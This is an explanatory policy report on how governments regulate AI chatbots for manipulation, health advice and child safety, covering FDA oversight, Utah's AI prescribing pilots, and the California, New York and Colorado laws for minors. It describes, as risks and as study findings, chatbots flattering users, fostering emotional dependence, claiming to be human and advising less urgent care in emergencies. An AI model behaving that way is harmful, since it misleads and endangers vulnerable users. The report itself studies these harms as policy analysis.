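### Tests for manipulation and emotional reliance

Neither state law names manipulation or emotional reliance as a harm. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as a risk that developers who sign must assess, and they commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But the code mainly covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that makes one widow dependent on it. Signing is optional, although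 Mätzler writes that the EU's AI Office expects developers who don't sign to meet the code's three chapters in another way.

The laboratories' own frameworks differ on persuasion and manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its safety framework for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm at scale. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety review before release.

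In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add a test for emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This test, the closest to the 14-year-old's situation, looks for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships with other people. OpenAI did not announce a score that would stop a release. A poor result would not by itself breach SB 53, because the frameworks that California enforces cover only catastrophic risk.

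## How does oversight by sector work, and does it protect patients?

Under sector-based oversight, existing regulators apply the laws they already enforce to AI in their fields, so new statutes are often unnecessary. A lender that uses an algorithm to refuse loans must still obey lending law, and a company that sells software to detect tumours must still obey medical device law. Regulators may publish guidance on how existing duties apply to AI.

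### Britain's sector-led policy

The United Kingdom has made this its general approach. In a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government gave existing regulators five principles to apply with the powers they already had: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. It created no AI regulator and gave the principles no legal force. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the framework still relies on separate laws and regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

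The government is less sure that this is enough for frontier models. Its spokesperson told Business Quarter that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported on a proposed clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

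By December, Britain planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement on safeguards before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That month the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory outside testing before release, EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reported. He argued that Britain depends on advanced American systems and that more rules could make them harder to get. This is an argument against any regulation of frontier developers, and it is no reason to think that sector regulators can manage the risks alone.

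*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has a chapter on problems with existing protections, including gaps, uncertain legal liability and the lack of effective remedies. The Online Safety Act has such a gap because it does not cover many standalone chatbots.

### The argument for regulating uses

Sector-based oversight rests on the idea that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, makes the case with recommendation algorithms. An algorithm that suggests investments can cause different harms from one that suggests social media posts. She would therefore leave the first to the securities regulator and the second to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, since each already knows the harms in its field.

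Diallo also argues that rules about outcomes last longer than rules about technology. In 2023 the US consumer finance regulator used the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act to tell lenders that they must explain a refusal even when an algorithm made the decision. Congress did not have to define AI first. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that rules on uses require legislators to predict those uses, because a duty to explain a refusal applies however the lender makes the decision.

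The argument for oversight by sector works best when it is clear who is responsible for a use. A lender knows that it is lending, and its regulator can identify it, but the developer of a general chatbot may not know, or may prefer not to know, that a user is using it as a therapist. Diallo concedes that users of a product that concerns several agencies may end up with weaker protection than they have now.

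In a 2023 comparison of EU and Chinese rules, the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, warned that sector regulators without technical and financial resources would be outmatched by the businesses they oversee. It also noted that a new administration can reverse an agency's interpretation of the law, citing the explanation requirements for credit algorithms, which changed between the Trump and Biden presidencies.

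### How software becomes a medical device

Health is a good test of the approach, because few fields have older or stronger regulators. In the United States, software becomes a medical device in three steps:

1. **Intended use.** A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. FDA regulations look for objective signs of intent, which include labels, advertising, statements by the company's representatives and the product's design.
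2. **Exclusions.** In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against low-risk products that make only general wellness claims, such as help with relaxation or sleep.
3. **Risk class.** Most low-risk devices can go on sale without review. A medium-risk device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a new kind of device needs its own review. The highest-risk devices need approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective.

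Suppose a company builds two apps on the same model and advertises one as a treatment for major depression and the other as a companion for stressful days. Only the depression app is clearly a medical device, although a grieving user could type the same sentence into both and receive the same reply.

The wellness exemption makes sense for products like meditation timers, which few people would want the FDA to review. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims, and perhaps the clinical trials that would support them, much as a capability trigger can discourage testing. The FDA can look past a disclaimer, as the Petrie-Flom Center argued about ChatGPT Health, but to do so it must investigate a product that its maker never submitted for review.

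### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA has not authorized any generative AI product to treat a mental health condition. Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of 1,614 authorized AI-enabled devices in September and found none, as reported in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app company. The agency has cleared other software treatments for mental illness, including Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026. Motivista is not a conversational AI.

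In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss AI devices for mental health. The experts wanted a clearer way to tell medical devices from general wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*.

The discussion paper that followed in August 2026 covers all kinds of generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, on risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards, AI agents and "master files" for foundation models. A master file is a confidential submission that lets the FDA review a supplier's component without the device maker seeing the details. Master files could give a health regulator some information about a general-purpose model whose developer doesn't make medical devices.

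The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported this approach but asked the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, the new framework will not cover a general chatbot unless the agency first decides that it is a device.

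The FDA's ideas are at an early stage. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency's paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its own suggestions. This uncertainty is a weakness because the main attraction of sector-based oversight is that the regulator already has its powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

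### State limits on AI therapy

American states license doctors and therapists, so several have treated AI therapy as a question of who may practise. Illinois passed the strictest of the early laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and, under some conditions, for records, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

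Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah chose regulation over a ban, and its 2025 act on mental health chatbots limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The act also covers any chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, whatever its maker claims, so it is harder for companies to avoid by changing their advertising.

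Illinois's ban on AI therapy exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company whose general chatbot never calls itself a therapist could fairly argue that the chatbot does not provide therapy, even when it discusses a user's panic attacks. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the law passed. Such a ban could therefore remove products designed for mental health and leave people with general chatbots.

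### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is also testing whether AI can do part of a doctor's job. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company's product for up to twelve months, renewable at most twice. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign. The company must report every month, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, and patients keep their right to sue.

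In each pilot, physicians check less as evidence builds up.

| Pilot | What the AI does | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews existing prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 drugs | A physician approves every renewal | A physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it | Physicians check random samples |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants | A physician approves the first 250 requests and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with agreement above 99% | Physicians check random samples each month |
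| Nolla Health | Issues new prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, for 500 patients | Physicians check a sample each week |

The Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state office describes a different process for such pilots, in which two physicians must approve every prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10 per cent. All three pilots exclude controlled substances, and Nolla's AI must turn away anyone under 18 or pregnant, so this sector rule includes protections for particular populations.

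The early stages should reveal common errors, but a rare one could easily appear for the first time after physicians had moved to sampling. If Legion's AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of at least one among the first 250 requests would be 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22 per cent. Over all 1,250 requests that physicians review individually, it would be about 71 per cent. Agreement with a physician is also an indirect measure, because it does not show whether patients got better.

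The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it, according to its letter of April 2026. Eleven of its fourteen members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal and the board's role was advisory. The board's objections had some effect, since it has now set up a working group that reviews proposals.

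About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit.

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a human prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If it doesn't intervene, patients' AI-specific protections come almost entirely from the state's agreements.

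### Is "patient" a population or a sector?

In most health law, a person gains a patient's protections by entering the health system, such as when a doctor accepts them, a clinic opens a record, or a pharmacy fills a prescription. Duties then fall on the professional or the manufacturer. These protections therefore depend mainly on contact with the health sector, although patients also resemble a protected population, since illness makes people easier to harm and research ethics rules give some of them extra protection.

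The distinction matters to the 40-year-old man who has begun to write about suicide. He might do so while renewing an antidepressant through Legion's pilot in Utah, or type the same words into a general chatbot at home in California.

| Protection | Renewing a prescription through Legion | Asking a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Response to signs of suicide | The AI must pass him to a human clinician | The company must keep a suicide protocol if the product counts as a companion chatbot |
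| Professional responsibility | A named, licensed physician | None |
| Compensation for harm | Malpractice and other claims | Ordinary claims against the company, with no treating doctor to sue |
| Health privacy law | Applies as it would without the pilot | Usually does not apply, because the company is not his health provider |
| Medical device law | Possible, but the FDA has not stepped in | Only if the company intends a medical use |

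He is just as ill in both cases. In the pilot, several people have a duty to notice and respond. At home, he may have only the suicide protocol, which comes from a companion chatbot law rather than health law. In a state without such a law, he might have no specific protection until after he was harmed.

### How many people ask, and how good are the answers?

Many more people are in the position of the man at home. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In October 2025 it had estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, which can miss cases or flag harmless conversations.

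Independent survey evidence on young people is consistent with this. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13 per cent had used generative AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, as had 22 per cent of those aged 18 to 21. Most users found the advice helpful, though this does not show that it was sound.

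A chatbot can give accurate medical answers when tested alone and still fail to help the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, and they chose the right level of care no more often than a control group using their usual sources. Users left out important details or misunderstood the replies. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting details from users, but the result is still a reason not to judge a health chatbot by its exam scores.

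For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, varied the details and collected 960 responses. In 52 per cent of the true emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed. The test used written cases rather than real conversations, but an FDA reviewer would probably want this result explained before the product went on sale.

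An earlier study, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025), found that chatbots' safeguards on suicide worked best for questions of very high or very low risk. Clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions directly, and the researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but their willingness to answer questions of intermediate risk did not follow the clinicians' ratings. The study used single questions, so it could not measure what happens over weeks of nightly conversation.

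A chatbot built for treatment can do better. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) assigned 210 adults to the chatbot Therabot or to a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, significantly more than on the waiting list. Researchers supervised the conversations and could step in, which users of a general chatbot cannot expect.

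## How do AI rules built around children work?

Rules built around children depend on the user's age, so a company can't avoid them by calling its product a wellness app, as it might with medical device rules. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. He quotes an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy group, who considers California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B the most comprehensive. Neither law's requirements apply yet, so there are no results to measure.

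### Who is covered by SB 1119?

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, California's first chatbot law. The definition depends partly on a chatbot's capabilities. The text of SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and voice assistants that don't form a relationship with the user. SB 1119 also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff.

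Nearly all the duties fall on companies that allow child users. A company that checks ages and keeps children out only has to explain its age checks on its website, according to the act's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This gives companies a strong reason to exclude teenagers.

### Check every user's age or protect everyone

A company can comply by finding out how old each user is. Under another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, the phone's operating system collects the user's age at account setup and gives each app one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. App developers must request this signal, and Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer that receives it as knowing the user's age bracket. If the signal can't establish the user's age, as when someone uses a web browser, the company must reasonably determine that the user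 is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law.

A company can instead skip the age checks and give every user the protections for children. The 14-year-old, the 40-year-old man and the 78-year-old widow would then all have the same safeguards. But the widow would also be held to a child's limit of two hours a day, and the company could lift it only if it actually knew she was an adult. A company with many paying adult customers will probably prefer to check ages.

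### What a company must do for children

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must write an assessment of the chatbot's risks to children. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must summarize its test results, describe its methods and justify any decision to use only public benchmarks. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

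No official has to approve the assessment. CalMatters reports that an earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators removed that duty, as well as punitive damages. The definition of psychological harm refers to "a reasonable child", so a harm that only an unusually fragile child would suffer might not count.

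The default settings for a child's account are stricter than anything in SB 243:

- The chatbot does not carry information from past conversations into new ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, and parents of children under 16 must also be able to switch off access completely. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay on.

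The act also lists fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual conversations with a child. Others concern emotional attachment, which the frontier model laws leave out, such as simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to depend on the chatbot for emotional support. Companies may not sell children's personal information from the chatbot or use it to target advertising in a conversation.

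Under the crisis protocol, the chatbot must refer a child to a crisis service if the conversation suggests a risk of suicide. If the company decides that a threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must tell the child when it notifies a parent, and it can't notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

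An existing chatbot needs its first independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years, plus an extra one before any major change that raises the risk to children. The Attorney General receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The public sees only a high-level summary.

### What changed from SB 243?

SB 243 gave a company three extra duties when it knew a user was a minor. The company had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. SB 1119 replaces those duties with a longer list. It keeps the protections for all users, including the suicide protocol and the notice that a chatbot isn't human when a reasonable person might be misled.

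The timing in SB 1119 looks like a drafting mistake. The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace SB 243's rules for minors begin on 1 July. On a plain reading, companies must start determining users' ages in January but will have no special rules for minors to apply until July.

SB 1119 also changed the penalties. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A child suing under SB 1119 can recover only actual losses, and emotional harm counts only if it is serious distress. But public prosecutors can now seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million, far more than the $1 million maximum per violation in California's frontier act.

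### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, regulates what a chatbot does in conversation and does not require risk assessments or audits. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve prohibited features:

1. Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions.
2. Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority.
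3. Presenting replies as its personal opinions or making emotional appeals.
4. Flattering the user.
5. Raising the user's emotions without being asked.
6. Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago.
7. Deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings.
8. Simulating companionship in any other way that the Attorney General bans by regulation.
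9. Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help.
11. Putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails.
12. Producing sexually explicit material.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, whether or not it could meet anyone's social needs. It exempts only internal business systems and bots limited to a specific purpose, such as customer service or research assistance. It therefore covers a homework chatbot that will also discuss a breakup.

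A company may offer these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. An adult who refuses an age check therefore gets the child's version. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that the governor's office confirmed the ban extends to users whose age has not been checked. Parents cannot consent to a banned feature.

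Under New York's law, the Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and courts can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. For a large developer, losing a model could cost far more than the fine. Unlike California's law, New York's does not create a right for families to sue.

The rule on old information could make a chatbot less safe. If the 14-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday, a chatbot that follows the rule can't use that fact on Tuesday. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to protect the child, but New York's does not. The Future of Privacy Forum's analyst told LaCasse that New York's categories are broad and don't make clear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

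### Where Colorado differs

Colorado's law also starts in January 2027. It covers publicly available AI that mainly simulates human conversation, and requires companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), most of the law's protections for minors apply to users the company knows are minors. Companies may not offer these users points or rewards that encourage more use, and must take technically feasible measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. Companies must also report every year to the Attorney General on their suicide protocols.

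Draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would define an evidence-based way to measure suicide risk as one that researchers have validated, such as an established screening questionnaire. They would also treat a conversation as continuous even if the user pauses or opens a new thread, so a company couldn't avoid duties tied to continuous use by restarting the chat.

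| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B | Colorado HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When protections for minors apply | Company knows the user is a minor | User is a child, or company chooses to protect everyone | User is a minor or unchecked | Company knows the user is a minor, after estimating age |
| Main approach | Notices and break reminders | Risk assessment, default limits, audits | Twelve banned features | Disclosures, content limits, account tools |
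| Parents' role | None | Can change the default settings | Cannot lift the ban | Parent or minor can manage settings |
| Start of main duties | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

### How sure must a company be?

A knowledge standard sets how sure a company must be of a user's age before its duties to minors begin. The table lists the main versions, from easiest for companies to strictest.

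| Standard | Example | What it encourages a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | SB 243 | Avoid asking about age, because an answer creates duties |
| Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | California Consumer Privacy Act | Act on obvious signs, but not look for them |
| Knowledge that the circumstances imply | The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in 2025 | Review the data it already has, and perhaps estimate ages to protect itself in court |
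| Duty to estimate age, then act on the result | Colorado | Check, but choose an inexpensive method that regulators will accept |
| Treat the user as a minor until a check says otherwise | SB 1119 and New York | Check thoroughly, exclude children, or restrict everyone |

An actual knowledge standard gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. Suppose the 14-year-old mentions a ninth-grade teacher every night. Under SB 243, the company could argue that it never knew her age, although a court might disagree if an employee had read the conversations. That argument would fail under New York's rule, because the company has to show that it checked.

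Even a standard in the middle of the table can lead companies to check every user's age. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes a post making this point about the House's child safety bill, by Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The bill doesn't explicitly require age verification, but Mullin expects companies to collect driver's licences, passports or face scans anyway, because they can't wait for a lawsuit to find out which users are teenagers.

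### How accurate is age assurance?

A company can infer a user's age from birth dates, documents, photographs or records such as a credit card. With a cryptographic check, a third party verifies the user's age and issues a token that proves only that the user is over 18.

California's device signal relies on the age someone enters when setting up the device, but the state's proposed rules for browsers would not accept an age entered that way. The same teenager could therefore face a strict check on a laptop and almost none on a phone whose owner entered the wrong age. Colorado has also passed a device-signal law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, an operating system provider that makes a good faith effort isn't liable for a wrong signal.

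Face estimates are least reliable near the legal age. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2024 that the average error on a large set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely to be too high or too low, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 × √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. The table uses that figure to estimate how many people of each age would pass as adults. The second cut-off adds a buffer by requiring anyone who looks under 25 to prove their age in some other way.

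| True age | Pass if the cut-off is 18 | Pass if the cut-off is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 19 | 60% | 6% |
| 22 | 85% | 22% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

These figures are rough, and a newer system trained on teenagers' faces should do better, but the trade-off remains. A cut-off of 18 lets through two in five 17-year-olds, while a cut-off of 25 stops nearly all of them but also sends most 22-year-olds to a document check.

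Checking for a legal age of 16 is harder still. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (October 2026) considers what strong checks look like at that age, which Britain needs to enforce its social media ban. Credit cards don't help 16- and 17-year-olds prove their age, because British banks issue them only to adults, and many 16-year-olds have no photo identification. A buffer of several years above 16 would send almost every older teenager to a second check. Ofcom's 2025 guidance on age checks for pornography required methods to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but set no maximum error rate.

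### Federal bills

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. It would require reasonable platform policies against a short list of harms, including sexual exploitation and drug sales, and parental controls for AI chatbots. States could still pass stricter laws.

The main Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, goes further by giving social media platforms a duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains that the duty would cover harms the House bill leaves out, such as eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. Opponents fear that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

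Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a separate CHATBOT Act in April, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. A Senate committee advanced rival bills in August, and the two chambers still had to agree on one text. When New York's governor signed her state's law in late October, LaCasse still described the states as acting without federal law.

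### Privacy for adults

Age checks also affect adults, whom the rules aren't meant to protect. A 40-year-old man writing to a chatbot about suicide may not want to show his passport to the company that stores those messages, so he may stop using the chatbot or move to one with weaker safeguards.

New York's law is meant to limit the intrusion. Companies must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They can use the information only to determine age, and must then delete it unless another law requires them to keep it. A company can accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. These rules reduce the privacy risk, although users have to trust the company to follow them.

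In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes an opt-in flag that parents would use to mark a child's device as belonging to a minor. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and adults would not have to prove their age. This is the best option for adult privacy, but the flag would not protect teenagers whose parents never turn it on, and those parents may also be the least likely to notice a problem.

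### Useful tools and parents' choices

Critics also worry that teenagers will lose tools that help them. In May, The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) objected that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The final law bans features but not access, which answers part of the complaint. However, a chatbot that plays a patient teacher could still breach the ban on claiming a professional relationship or a position of authority.

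In 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour (California Legislature, 2025). He feared that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using the chatbots. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures instead of a guarantee, but it could have a similar effect because it is lenient toward companies that exclude children. Character.AI, a popular companion app, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, before any state required it.

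Another objection is that legislators are making decisions that belong to families. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticizes the federal bill as a single mandate for how teenagers use AI. Ambrose opposes time limits set by law and prefers controls that parents can adjust. SB 1119 is close to that position because families with linked accounts can change its default limits, but the limits are fixed for a 17-year-old whose parents are absent or uninterested. New York gives parents no choice, which is easier to defend for rules on self-harm content than for rules on chatbots offering opinions about novels.

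### How far can free speech law let states go?

The U.S. First Amendment protects children's speech and access to ideas as well as adults'. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that the state had no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gave states more room to regulate. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law can pass if it serves an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to such material, so a state can require proof of age even though that burdens adults.

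The ruling supports age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It offers much less support for restricting opinions, flattery or conversations about feelings, because minors generally have a right to hear those. A state could reply that it is regulating a product's design, such as its memory or notifications, and not the ideas it expresses. That reply is stronger for California's default settings than for New York's ban on personal opinions.

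NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has brought many of the cases that will guide courts:

- In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression.
- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content online. SB 1119's risk assessment could face the same challenge, although it concerns harms from the company's own product.
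- In another *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the same court left most of California's 2024 social media law in place, and considered it too early to rule on the age assurance provisions. SB 1119 relies on that law's standard for browser users.
- In *NetChoice v. Fitch* (2025), the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring social media age checks while the case continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

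Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, declined to rule at that stage that they were. If higher courts rule that they are not, most of these objections would lose their force, though adults could still object to showing identification to use a chatbot.

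## Have online safety regimes for children reduced harm?

The strictest chatbot laws for children are not yet in force, so the best guide to their likely effects is the record of older laws on websites and social media. Such laws can change what companies do, what children encounter online, and children's well-being, but an improvement in one may not lead to an improvement in the next. A platform can check every user's age and still show a 13-year-old videos about extreme dieting, and a child who sees fewer of those videos may be no happier.

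So far companies have changed a lot, but British children report seeing about as much harmful content as before, and there is very little evidence on whether children are better off.

### What does British law require?

The Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, is a set of 15 standards from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Companies have had to follow it since September 2021 if under-18s are likely to use their service. The Code concerns personal data. Privacy settings must be high by default, location tracking and profiling should normally be off, and companies should not nudge children into giving up their privacy. A company can establish users' ages or apply the standards to everyone, much the same choice that SB 1119 now offers in California.

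Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required services on which users share material to prevent children from encountering pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The services must also protect children from other harmful content, including bullying, hatred, violence and dangerous stunts. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

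The Act requires strong age checks only where a service allows the worst kinds of material. A platform whose rules ban eating disorder videos has no automatic duty to check ages, although Ofcom's code recommends checks if the platform cannot remove the videos. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on under-16s using certain social media services, which it expects to start in spring 2027.

### What did companies change?

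Several large platforms changed their settings for teenagers in 2021, shortly before the Children's Code deadline. TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private by default, Instagram did the same for new users of that age, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, with the most, 42, in 2021. The timing suggests that the Code mattered, but American politicians were pressing the same companies that year. The count also doesn't measure how many children kept the new settings.

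Age checks rose sharply after July 2025. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) uses data that the regulator required from 32 services. These services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. The number of checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because services kept a record of who had already passed.

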